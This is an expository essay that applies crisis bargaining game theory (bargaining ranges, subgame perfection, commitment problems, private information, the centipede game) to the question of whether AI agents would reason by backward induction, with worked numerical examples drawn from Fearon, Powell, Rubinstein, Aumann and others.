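# Would AI agents reason by backward induction, as crisis bargaining models assume?

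## How crisis bargaining models use backward induction

In crisis bargaining models, a branch of game theory, two sides dispute something of value, such as territory, and either agree on a division or fight over it. Political scientists use these models to explain why states go to war. Most of the models rely on backward induction, which means solving a game from its last decision to its first. The analyst works out what the last player to move would choose, replaces that decision with its result, and repeats this until only the opening move is left. Slantchev's (2008) *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes for political scientists, traces the method to Zermelo's 1913 proof that chess has an optimal way of playing.

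Crisis bargaining models assume that the players themselves reason by backward induction. It is much less clear whether AI agents that bargain or make threats would reason this way. The assumption combines several separate requirements for a player, and we need to know what they are to ask the question properly.

### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree on them beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting. This is true even if a leader expected to gain more from the war than it cost, because a deal could have delivered the same gain at a lower cost. Fearon does not deny that some leaders are irrational, or that some enjoy the gains of war while their soldiers suffer the harm, but he sets those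 cases aside to ask what could stop two rational states from finding a deal that both prefer to war.

A little algebra shows that such a deal exists. Let the disputed good be worth 1, and let x be A's share, so that B gets 1 - x. If the two sides fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 - p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, so war is worth p - c_A to A and 1 - p - c_B to B.

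A will accept any share x of at least p - c_A. B will accept if 1 - x is at least 1 - p - c_B, or equivalently if x ≤ p + c_B. Both sides will therefore accept any division from p - c_A to p + c_B, which is called the bargaining range. Each side's cost of war widens the range by making that side willing to accept less. The range is c_A + c_B wide, so if fighting is costly to either side, there are divisions that both prefer to war.

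If each side has a 0.5 probability of winning a prize worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, then war is worth 0.4 to each. Both would accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. An even split would leave both 0.1 better off than fighting.

Fearon measures each side's cost of war relative to the value it places on the disputed good, so the same destruction counts as a larger cost when the good matters less. If the good mattered half as much to both sides and the damage stayed the same, each cost would be 0.2 and the range would run from 0.3 to 0.7.

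The result needs three conditions, none of which Fearon considers especially demanding. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not be risk-seeking. And the good must be divisible, or side payments must make it so.

The bargaining range follows from the costs alone, without any backward induction, and would exist even between two players who never thought past their next move. But the range doesn't determine which division the two sides would reach, or whether they would reach one. To predict that, the model needs an order of moves and an assumption about how each side expects the other to respond.

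### One offer, solved from the end

In Fearon's simplest game, A imposes a new division as the status quo, and B either goes along with it or fights. Each side moves once, and both know all the payoffs.

Backward induction starts with B. By the time B has to choose, A's offer is on the table and nothing B does can change it. Fighting is worth 0.4 to B, so B accepts any offer that leaves it at least 0.4. A can work this out in advance, and so A can attach a result to every offer it might make:

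| A asks to keep | B gets by accepting | B gets by fighting | B's reply | A ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4 | accepts | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | accepts | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | accepts (a tie) | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | fights | 0.4 |

A's best choice is to keep 0.6 and offer B 0.4. B accepts, and there is no war. A gets all of the 0.2 saved by avoiding war only because B cannot make a counteroffer.

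In the third row, B does equally well by accepting 0.4 or fighting. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, points out that plain backward induction gives no guidance when a player is indifferent. In this game, however, the only stable solution has B accepting. If B fought over an offer of exactly 0.4, A would want to offer slightly more, and since a smaller increase would always be better, A would have no best offer.

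The tie does matter if the good can be divided only into lumps. In Slantchev's example, two players divide two indivisible units, and the game has two solutions. In one, the responder accepts an offer of nothing, and in the other it refuses anything less than one unit. Similarly, if shares here came only in tenths, B could refuse 0.4, and A would then do best to offer 0.5. So even perfect reasoning does not always lead to a single prediction.

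### Threats that B would not carry out

Now suppose B announces that it will fight if offered less than 0.55, and A believes it. A can offer 0.55 and keep 0.45, or offer less and face a war worth 0.4 to A. A therefore offers 0.55, and B has no reason to change its plan.

This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. B could have drawn its line anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of at 0.55, and A would still have had no reason to defy it. Every division in the bargaining range is therefore the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, so the concept alone can't predict which division the two sides will agree on.

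The 0.55 equilibrium is weak because B never has to act on its threat. Suppose A ignores the announcement and offers 0.5. The threat has already failed to raise A's offer to 0.55, and B would get only 0.4 by fighting, so it does better to accept. Even if A offered 0.4, B would gain nothing from a war. If A thinks this through, it will not believe the announcement and will offer 0.4.

In 1965, Reinhard Selten became the first to argue that some Nash equilibria are less reasonable than others for this kind of reason. He proposed the subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. A subgame is what remains of the game after some sequence of moves. After an offer of 0.5, B can accept and get 0.5 or fight and get 0.4, so fighting is not a best reply. The 0.55 equilibrium has B fight there,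 so it is not subgame perfect, even though no one ever makes that offer.

In this literature, calling a threat "credible" means only that its maker would want to carry it out if defied. Since war is worth 0.4 to B, its threat to fight over an offer of 0.3 is credible, but a threat to fight over 0.5 is not, however sincere B is and however strong its army. Promises work the same way. Slantchev (2014), in a lecture on the use of force from *National Security Strategy*, treats credible threats and promises as the basic building block of the theory.

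A player is sequentially rational if, at each decision, it chooses what is best from there on given its current beliefs. These beliefs matter when players have private information. For example, B may know its own cost of war while A can only guess at it, so A has to choose its offer based on what it believes about that cost. The counterpart of subgame perfect equilibrium for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires every player to be sequentially rational, and it requires their beliefs to follow from the strategies and the observed moves by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence) wherever that rule applies. The rule doesn't apply after a move that had zero probability under the strategies, and the theory then lets the player believe almost anything.

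Fearon's proofs use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the backward induction assumption enters through B's decision to fight. B fights if and only if its cost is less than x - p. If p is 0.5 and A demands 0.6, B fights when its cost is below 0.1. Fearon derives this rule directly from subgame perfection and offers no psychological argument for it. A then uses the rule to decide how much to demand. Private information can lead to war in this model, but only if B responds in this forward-looking way and A expects it to.

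### A crisis with three moves

The single offer is an easy test, since A has to look only one reply ahead. Slantchev gives a longer example in the 2014 lecture. A challenger can escalate a dispute or leave it alone. If it escalates, a defender can resist or give in. If the defender resists, the challenger must attack or back down.

Both sides get 0 if the status quo holds. If the defender gives in, the challenger gets 10 and the defender loses 10. If the challenger backs down, the defender gets 10 and the challenger loses 10. If they go to war, the defender loses 12, and so does a weak challenger.

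Backward induction starts from the last move. A weak challenger that meets resistance will back down, because it would lose 10 by backing down and 12 by fighting. The defender foresees this, so it would resist and expect to gain 10. The challenger foresees the resistance and does not escalate. If the challenger is tough, it would lose only 1 in a war, and the defender would lose 15. It will attack at the last move, because backing down would mean losing 10. The defender would rather lose 10 by giving in than 15 by fighting, so it gives in, and the challenger escalates and wins without a fight.

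What would happen in a war determines the opening move two steps earlier, even though no war takes place in either version. Nash equilibrium alone does not capture this effect. Slantchev finds the same three Nash equilibria (counting only strategies without randomizing) whether the challenger is weak or tough. The challenger's strength makes a difference only when he requires every threat to be credible.

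The game also requires more complicated reasoning than the single offer does. To choose its first move, the challenger must predict the defender's choice, which depends on what the defender expects the challenger to do at the end. Longer games add more layers of expectations about expectations.

### Bargaining without a last round

In most negotiations, a side that dislikes an offer can make another. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1 until one accepts the other's proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. The players have a reason to agree early because they are impatient. A share received one round later is worth only a fraction d1 of its present value to player 1, and a fraction d2 to player 2.

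Literal backward induction cannot solve this game because there is no last move to start from, as Osborne and Slantchev both note. Subgame perfection still applies because it requires only that the players' strategies be best replies to each other from every point onward, and this condition makes sense even in a game with no end.

The gain in precision is large. Nash equilibrium again permits any division whatever. A player can, for instance, demand a given share at the outset and plan to refuse every later offer for ever. But a player that actually faced a decent offer would take it, so the plan collapses once one examines it from the middle of the game. Rubinstein showed that a single division survives, in which the player who makes the opening proposal receives

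(1 - d2) / (1 - d1·d2).

Slantchev's notes derive this formula for equally patient players, and the same argument works when their patience differs. Suppose player 1 always proposes to keep x for itself, and player 2 always proposes to keep y. If player 2 refuses an offer, it can have y next round, which is worth d2·y now. Player 1 must offer at least that and has no reason to offer more, so 1 - x = d2·y. By the same logic, 1 - y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the formula.

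If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1, who proposes first, gets about 0.526 and player 2 gets about 0.474, and they settle at once. If player 2's factor is 0.8 instead, player 1's share rises to about 0.714. A player therefore gets less by being less patient, and slightly less by moving second. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of delay subtracts a fixed amount from each player's payoff. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, player 1 gets everything. If player 1 loses more, player 1 gets only the amount that player 2 loses in one round.

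This is a model of bargaining in general. It does not include war, and the only consequence of disagreement is delay. Still, it gave researchers who study conflict a template, and Slantchev mentions that he uses variants of it in his work on negotiations during wars. Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985) extends the approach to a player who does not know how patient its opponent is. The division is then typically unique and depends on what that player believes at the start.

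Some versions of the bargaining model do not predict one exact division, though. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) had the players play another game between offers, which determined their payoffs until they agreed, and found that there can be several perfect equilibria. Rivals in a crisis can usually affect each other between offers too, so it would be unwise to expect one exact division in real cases, even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

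### Three parts of the assumption

In one interpretation of subgame perfect equilibrium, players don't need to reason backward. Osborne describes players who meet many opponents over a long time. Players occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so everyone eventually learns how others respond even to unusual moves. They can settle into the equilibrium from experience, without knowing what their opponents want or whether they are rational. This seems a poor description of crises, which leaders seldom face. The interpretation relevant to crises is that a player knows the others' preferences, knows that they are rational, and deduces what they will do.

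On that reading, the models assume that a player looks ahead to the end of the game, does what is best at each point when it gets there, and expects the other side to do both. These three assumptions are usually grouped together as rationality, but they can fail separately, and each failure leads to different behavior in the single-offer game.

Backward induction requires each side to look ahead. If A never considers B's reply, it may ask for 0.7 simply because 0.7 is more than 0.6. B then fights, and each side ends up with 0.4. B would have had 0.4 in the peaceful solution too, so the entire loss of 0.2 falls on A. In the three-move crisis, a defender can make the opposite error and give in to a bluff, because it sees that the challenger could attack but doesn't consider whether the challenger would want to.

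An agent can understand the game perfectly well and still not do what is best at each point. Suppose B really would fight over anything under 0.55, and A knows it. B then gets 0.55 instead of the 0.4 it gets in the models, because it would not reconsider. The standard analysis excludes such a player by assumption. Osborne stresses, about a similar game between two firms, that the model assumes no one can commit in advance, and that the analysis would be different with commitment. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best at the start and does not choose again, so it would not need the outside device that people usually imagine binding a player to a commitment.

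The assumption also comes with a test, and whether such an agent passes depends on how one compares its options. Slantchev proves that in a finite game one can test for subgame perfection by changing one move at a time while keeping the rest of the plan and the other players' plans fixed. If no single change makes the player better off, no combination of changes does either. B's plan to fight when offered 0.5 fails the test, because at that point accepting is better by 0.1. But the test holds A's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't account for whether A would have made a different offer to a different sort of B.

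The remaining factor is what each side expects of the other. Suppose A reasons flawlessly but is unsure whether B would carry out its threat to fight unless it gets 0.55. Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B would fight. Offering 0.4 gives A 0.6 if B is bluffing and 0.4 if B fights, for an average of 0.6 - 0.2r. Offering 0.55 gives A a certain 0.45. The two are equal when r is 0.75, so A should offer 0.4 and accept some risk of war if r is lower, and offer 0.55 if r is higher.

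So an A that offers 0.55 may have failed to work out B's reply, may know that B keeps to its plans, or may think B's threat is more than 75% likely to be genuine. Because the offer is the same in all three cases, researchers would have to change what A knows about B, or how many steps the game has, to tell them apart.

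## Which explanations of war depend on backward induction

The bargaining range exists whether or not anyone reasons backward, so to explain a war is to explain why two sides fail to settle inside that range. In some explanations, a side fights because of what it expects to happen several moves later, while in others it would fight even if it considered only its immediate choice.

Fearon traces war between rational states to two main obstacles. One is private information that a side has reasons to misrepresent. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He accepts that a good might be impossible to divide, but doubts that this often matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is really another commitment problem. The explanations they discuss require different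 amounts of foresight:

| Explanation | Why the sides fail to settle | What a player must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | A side that is growing stronger cannot promise to stay moderate | The rival's demands after power has shifted |
| Strategic territory | A concession makes the other side stronger | The further demands that would follow |
| Cost of deterrence | Guarding the peace costs more over time than a war to remove the threat | Its own future spending, and an attack if it stopped |
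| First-strike advantage | Whoever attacks first is more likely to win | Nothing, if the advantage is large enough |
| Indivisible good | The loser of a lottery for the good would fight | Nothing, since the loser fights once it has lost |
| Private information | One side cannot tell what the other would accept | The other side's reply to each offer |

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, add two more explanations. Leaders may have different interests from the people they represent, and in a dispute with many parties, some coalition may be able to block every agreement. Neither explanation depends much on backward induction. A leader who enjoys the gains of a war and suffers none of its harms can prefer fighting without predicting anyone's later moves. Powell describes an exception, a faction that has to look ahead because it fights to improve its chances of staying in power.

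### Preventive war

The preventive war explanation depends on backward induction more than the others do. In Powell's model, two sides divide a new good in every period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either side can fight to lock in an expected share of all future goods, but fighting destroys part of them. The amount each side could lock in changes over time because one side is growing stronger.

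To avoid war, the growing side has to offer its rival enough while the growing side is still weak. It can hand over all of the present good and promise part of the later ones. But once it is strong, it will not accept less than it could get by fighting, so the rival won't believe a promise that would require it to. If the present good plus the believable part of the promise is worth less to the rival than war, the rival attacks before the growing side becomes strong.

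Let V be the value of all the goods from the present one onward, M the value of war to the growing side, N the value of war to its rival, and d the discount factor. Powell shows that bargaining fails when

d·M(next period) - M(now) > V - [M(now) + N(now)].

The left side is how much power the growing party gains from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties would save by not fighting.

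An invented two-period example, not taken from Powell, shows the reasoning. A good worth 1 is available in each period, and both sides value the second period as much as the first. B makes the offers. The winner of a war in the first period gets both periods' goods. A would win that war with probability 0.7, and fighting it would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If the first period passes peacefully, A's chance of winning falls to 0.2, and a later war over the remaining good would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05.

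Backward induction starts in the second period, when war is worth 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15 to A and 0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75 to B. B would concede at most 0.25, but because it makes the offers, it has to concede only 0.15.

In the first period, war is worth 1.4 - 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5 to B. The most B can give A in that period is the whole first good, worth 1. Even if B later conceded its limit of 0.25, peace would bring A only 1.25, so A attacks.

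Both sides would do better than war if B gave up all of the first good and then between 0.3 and 0.5 of the second. At 0.4, for example, A would have 1.4 and B would have 0.6. B would promise 0.4, but in the second period it could offer 0.15 and A would have to accept. A works this out in advance and does not believe the promise. The war would be avoided if B kept promises even when breaking them would benefit it. The numbers satisfy Powell's condition because the value of war to B rises by 0.25 between the periods, which is more than the surplus of 0.2.

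Fearon stresses that A, the declining side, attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects B to attack. A can have this fear even if it understands B's motives correctly. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian power. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary without attacking it, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon thinks this fear mainly made German leaders more willing to risk war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

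Fearon also observes that the declining side has its own commitment problem. He argues that if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack early. In the example above, this commitment would not be enough to keep A from attacking early, because B would rather fight in the second period than concede more than 0.25. Even if B fully believed A's threat, A would get only 1.25 in total.

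### The same dispute with less foresight

If A instead looks only at the present period, fighting for the first good is worth 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6, so A accepts an offer of 0.6 and there is no war. In the second period B offers 0.15, and A has to accept that too. A ends with 0.75 and B with 1.25. Limited foresight prevents the war and saves the 0.2 that fighting would have destroyed, but A is 0.55 worse off than if it had attacked.

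A could also avoid the war by trusting B. Suppose A considers both periods but takes B's promise of 0.4 at face value. It accepts the first good, expects 1.4 in total, and gets 1.15 when B breaks its word. This A plans ahead but doesn't work out what B will want once B is strong.

The opposite can happen when the proposer is the one that doesn't look ahead. If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, with the other numbers unchanged, a later war is worth 0.35 to A and 0.55 to B, and B will offer A 0.35 in the second period. A can get 1.3 by fighting now, so B has to offer it 0.95 of the first good. B gets 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.7 from this deal and only 0.5 from war, so when both sides have full foresight, B makes the offer and there is no war.

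If B considers only the present, it will see that fighting for the first good is worth 0.6 to A, and will offer 0.6. But A adds the 0.35 it expects later, for a total of 0.95, and attacks. B loses 0.2 because it did not foresee the refusal and demanded too much.

The table gives the outcome for each combination, on the assumption that a B with full foresight knows how A reasons.

| A's later chance of winning | A considers | B considers | Outcome | A's total | B's total |
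|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | both periods | either | war | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | the present | either | peace | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | both periods | both periods | peace | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | both periods | the present | war | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | the present | either | peace | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Knowing that an agent cannot reason backward is therefore not enough to predict whether war becomes more or less likely. In this example, short-sightedness prevents war if the side that would attack is short-sighted, but can cause war if the side that has to buy the other off is.

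The prediction also depends on what B believes. If A's later chance is 0.2 and B wrongly thinks that A looks ahead, B will expect every offer to fail. B then has no reason to offer 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a short-sighted A would fight rather than accept 0.5.

### Other commitment problems

Sometimes the disputed good is a source of power. A side that gives up the Golan Heights, for example, will be weaker in later talks. Fearon cites Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he might use the islands to press for more. A government that weighed only the value of the islands themselves might have given them up.

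Looking ahead does not always lead to war in these disputes. Powell recounts a later model of Fearon's in which each small piece of territory shifts the balance of power only slightly, and one side makes a series of demands, the other gives in to each, and they never fight. War requires a sudden jump in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. In Powell's own version the jump has to be fairly large. If war destroys a fifth of the good, control of the pass must raise the chance of victory by at least 0.25 for war to occur.

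Peace can also be expensive, because a state may be able to deter an attack only by spending heavily on its military every year. Powell shows that such a state may prefer one war that could end the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. A government might attack for this reason if it added up its spending over later years, but would keep paying if it considered only this year's budget. The foresight it needs is mostly about its own spending.

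Two sides need much less foresight to end up at war when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7 and that war costs each side 0.1. Striking first is then worth 0.6, and no division can give both sides that much. Under an even split, both would want to attack because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If A has 0.65 and B has 0.35, only B wants to attack, but if A foresees this, it strikes first and gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. War breaks out either way, and foresight only determines who strikes first. Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common, and notes that leaders did not reason in such terms even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

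An indivisible good can likewise lead to war between players who never look ahead. Powell points out that two sides could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the good as a war would, without the destruction. Both would prefer this to fighting, but the loser may not accept the result. Suppose the good is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The loser of the lottery can then accept nothing or fight for an expected 0.4. Players who foresaw this would skip the lottery, but players who didn't would hold it, and the loser would then start a war.

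### Private information

Explanations based on private information require some foresight, but less than the preventive war explanation does. Game theorists call each possible version of a player a type. A model might include many types of B, each with a different cost of war.

Suppose that each side would win a war with probability 0.5, that war costs A 0.1, and that B's cost, which only B knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Sequential rationality gives the same rule as before: B fights over a demand of x if its cost is below x - 0.5. A can therefore attach a risk of war to every demand:

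| A demands | Types of B that fight | Risk of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | costs below 0.1 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | costs below 0.15 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.7 | costs below 0.2 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | costs below 0.3 | 75% | 0.5 |

A's best demand is 0.65, which carries a 37.5% chance of war. A could avoid all risk of war by demanding 0.5, but it would do slightly worse. Neither side has made a mistake, and there would have been no war if A had known B's cost.

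If A demanded the whole good without considering how B would reply, every type of B would fight. The cause of the war would be A's failure to look ahead, not B's private information.

Fearon extends the model to let B state its cost at the start, and finds that this does not prevent the problem if the statement itself has no effect on payoffs. Whatever its cost, B would make whichever statement led A to demand least, so A learns nothing useful. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, its demand and the risk of war are the same as before. German leaders gave little weight to Russian warnings in July 1914 for this reason. The German Secretary of State had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

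This part of the explanation requires more foresight, because B has to anticipate how A will use the statement, and A has to realise that B has done so. If B reported its true cost and A believed it, A would demand the most that B would accept. There would be no war, but B would lose the advantage of A not knowing its cost. If B's cost were 0.3, for example, it would get 0.2 instead of the 0.35 that it gets when A demands 0.65.

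Risky actions can be more informative than words. A state that mobilises its troops may show that it is willing to fight, because a less determined state would not want to run the risk. But as Fearon points out, the action is informative partly because it makes war more likely.

Two sides can also fail to settle because each is too confident of winning. This explanation doesn't depend on backward induction. If both were sure of winning a war but expected losses worth 10% of the prize, both would insist on at least 90% of it. Fearon counts this as a rationalist explanation only when the sides have different information. If they have the same information and disagree because the problem is too complicated for them, he calls it bounded rationality. He suspects bounded rationality may be the more important cause of such disagreements. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate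 of their chances of winning because an opponent stood firm, although leaders often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight.

The two main explanations also imply different lengths of war. Jackson and Morelli argue that fighting makes relative strength clearer, so a war that began because of private information can end in a deal, provided both sides would keep it. A war that began because no one could enforce a deal may continue until one side wins or the losses become overwhelming. Powell agrees that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, and adds that it gets some other wars wrong. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became less willing to accommodate him as it grew more certain of them. If Powell is right, some of the most important wars come from commitment problems, and commitment models require the most foresight from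 players.

### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

The calculation with B's cost assumed a single offer. Different rules about who makes offers and when the two sides may fight can give different results, and real crises have no fixed rules. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore look for conclusions that hold under every set of such rules.

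They rely on a theorem called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a simpler game in which each side only reports its type, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. So if no truthful-reporting game has some property, such as guaranteed peace, then no bargaining procedure has it.

When the uncertainty is about the costs of war, Fey and Ramsay find that a procedure can guarantee peace. An arbitrator could propose that each side receive a share equal to its known chance of winning, which is at least as good for it as war, whatever its costs. But if costs can be as low as zero, any equilibrium that always avoids war must give a country that same expected share whatever its costs. Otherwise, a country whose costs would bring it a smaller share would act as if it had different costs, since doing so would carry no risk of war.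 Being more willing to fight can therefore get a country a better outcome only if there is some chance of war.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Jackson and Morelli give a case in which a country is equally likely to be strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/4 chance. To be sure of peace, its opponent must offer enough to satisfy the strong type, and the weak type can claim the same amount. The opponent then keeps 1/4 plus the country's cost of war. If it fights instead, it gets 1/2 on average, minus its own cost. If each side's cost is below 1/8, the opponent prefers war to a deal that both types would accept.

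Fey and Ramsay prove a general version. They add the chances of victory that each side's strongest type expects, then subtract 1 to get a threshold for the combined costs of war. If the costs are below the threshold, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace, though a third party could make up the difference by paying the two sides to settle. If the costs are higher, some procedure can guarantee peace, but not every procedure will. In the example, the threshold is 3/4 + 1/2 - 1 = 1/4, or a cost of 1/8 for each side.

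None of this requires subgame perfection. Fey and Ramsay use Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which extends Nash equilibrium to players with private information, so their impossibility result holds even if some threats are not credible. The result could apply to AI agents that had learned from long practice to respond well to each other, even if they could not solve a game by reasoning backward from its last move. It does not cover the short-sighted players in the two-period example, who are not in equilibrium because B wrongly expects A to accept 0.6.

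The guarantee also depends on what "voluntary" means. Fey and Ramsay require each side to have some action that, whatever the other does, leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. In the single-offer game, B can do this by refusing, and A can do it by demanding everything. A country can still choose force after it has seen the terms and considered what they reveal about its opponent, whereas economists usually assume that people cannot back out of a contract. An agent that had bound itself to accept an arbitrator's decision would not meet this condition. Nor would a dispute in which war begins only if both sides choose it, which some researchers assume and which leads to different conclusions. One result holds even without the condition. When costs are private, a country with a higher cost of war never faces a greater expected risk of war, or expects a better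 outcome, than one with a lower cost.

The freedom to refuse a settlement is different from the freedom to break one later. Fey and Ramsay assume that a dispute ends in either a settlement or a war, so a rival cannot grow stronger after a settlement and demand more. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, note that many game-theoretic models assume strong forms of commitment, even though scholars of international security doubt that anyone can enforce agreements between states. They examine two of these forms, the ability to commit to a settlement and the ability to commit to ending talks and going to war. In a model with either ability, part of what the players will do at the end is already fixed, so they have less to work out by backward induction.

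## When a rational player may depart from backward induction

A player that can solve a game by backward induction may still have a good reason not to play the solution, because its best move also depends on how it expects the opponent to play. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, repeat an old observation that it is rational to play "irrationally" against an irrational opponent.

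### The centipede game

The standard example is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can either stop the game or pass. Passing increases the total payoff, but a player who passes loses a little if the other then stops. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives a version that can have any number of moves. With four moves, the payoffs are:

| Where the game stops | Who stops it | Ann gets | Bob gets |
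|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| Move 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| After move 4 | nobody | 6 | 5 |

At move 4 Bob would stop, because stopping gives him 6 and passing gives him 5. Ann would therefore stop at move 3, to get 4 instead of 3. Bob would stop at move 2 for the same reason, so Ann stops at move 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they would have got 6 and 5 if both had passed every time.

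Suppose that Ann has worked all this out but isn't sure that Bob has. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1. If he passes too, she can stop at move 3 and get 4. Passing is better than taking 2 if she thinks the probability that Bob will pass is above 1/3. At move 2, Bob can take 4, or he can pass and get 3 if Ann stops and 6 if she passes. Passing is better for him if he thinks the probability that Ann will pass is above 1/3.

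So if Ann passes, she may have failed to look four moves ahead, or she may have looked ahead and concluded that Bob has a 40% chance of passing.

### Aumann's argument

To be sure that Bob will stop at move 2, Ann needs to know more than that he is rational. Bob stops at move 2 only if he knows that Ann would stop at move 3, and she would stop there only if she knew that he would stop at move 4. Ann therefore has to know that Bob knows that she knows that he is rational. A longer game would require more layers of knowledge about what the other player knows.

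Common knowledge of rationality includes all of these layers. It means that every player is rational, knows that every player is rational, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Common belief in rationality is the same idea with belief in place of knowledge.

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality in a game of perfect information (where everyone sees all earlier moves), play reaches the backward induction outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains the result for a class of games with only one backward induction outcome, which avoids the problem of ties. The proof requires players to be rational at every decision, including those they know they will never face. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.

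In his 1998 paper, Aumann shows that a weaker assumption is enough to make the first player stop immediately in the centipede game. He assumes only that players choose rationally at the moves they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. Suppose move 3 is the last move that play could reach under these assumptions. Ann must stop there, since play can't go any further. At move 2, Bob knows this, so he knows that he will get 3 by passing and 4 by stopping. He would therefore stop, and play could not reach move 3. The same argument rules out every move except the first, so Ann stops there. Aumann adds that this weaker assumption is not enough to guarantee the backward induction outcome in every game.

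Both theorems imply that Ann stops at once if rationality is common knowledge, but her own rationality isn't enough to imply this. Knowledge here means absolute certainty, even in a version of the theorem where players otherwise weigh probabilities. Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, points out that what players know must also be true. No government knows this much about a rival, so the theorems are more useful for stating what backward induction requires than for predicting that capable players will follow it.

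### What Bob should think after Ann passes

Suppose that Ann passes at move 1. If rationality had been common knowledge, she would have stopped, so Bob now knows that it was not. In lecture slides about a similar game, Pacuit and Roy suggest that Ann may have passed because she has doubts about Bob, such as whether he is rational, or because she made a mistake.

Bob's next move depends on which explanation he believes. He should stop and take 4 if he thinks Ann slipped and will be careful from now on, but pass if he thinks she is fairly likely to pass again. If Ann can foresee that passing at move 1 might lead Bob to pass too, she has a reason to do so, even though she is rational.

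Binmore raised this kind of objection in 1987. He later wrote that one part of it had become generally accepted: rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward induction strategies after someone had deviated. Reny proved a related result, which Asheim explains with a three-move centipede game. If Ann believes that Bob is rational and that he expects her to stop at her second move, she must expect him to stop before then, so her only good choice is to stop at her first move. If she continues instead, Bob can't believe both that she is rational and that she holds those beliefs about him. In such games, common belief in rationality cannot hold at every point.

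Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality leads to backward induction, and Stalnaker proved that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that both proofs are correct but interpret the condition "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Stalnaker lets players change their beliefs about each other when they reach an unexpected point. Asheim notes that in Aumann's model one can't ask how a player would revise his beliefs.

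Aumann considers the objection unsound and says the 1998 proof avoids it, because the proof doesn't rely on what players would do at moves they never reach. But the proof can't be used to work out what Bob should do once Ann has passed, because by then its assumption has failed. This limit matters a great deal for crisis bargaining, where credible threats concern moves that the other side never makes in equilibrium.

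Ben-Porath assumed only that the players are certain of each other's rationality at the start of the game, meaning they give it probability one. Unlike knowledge, certainty can be mistaken. Suppose the game in the table ends after move 3, so that if Ann passes there, she gets 3 and Bob gets 6. Ben-Porath's assumption then allows Ann to stop at once, or to pass and plan to stop at move 3. It allows Bob to stop or pass.

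Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann will stop at move 1. If she passes instead, Bayes' rule no longer limits what he may believe. He may decide that she will probably pass again, which makes passing his best choice. If Ann expects this, she can rationally pass at move 1 and stop at move 3. She then gets 4 instead of 2, even though both players are rational and were certain of each other's rationality at the start.

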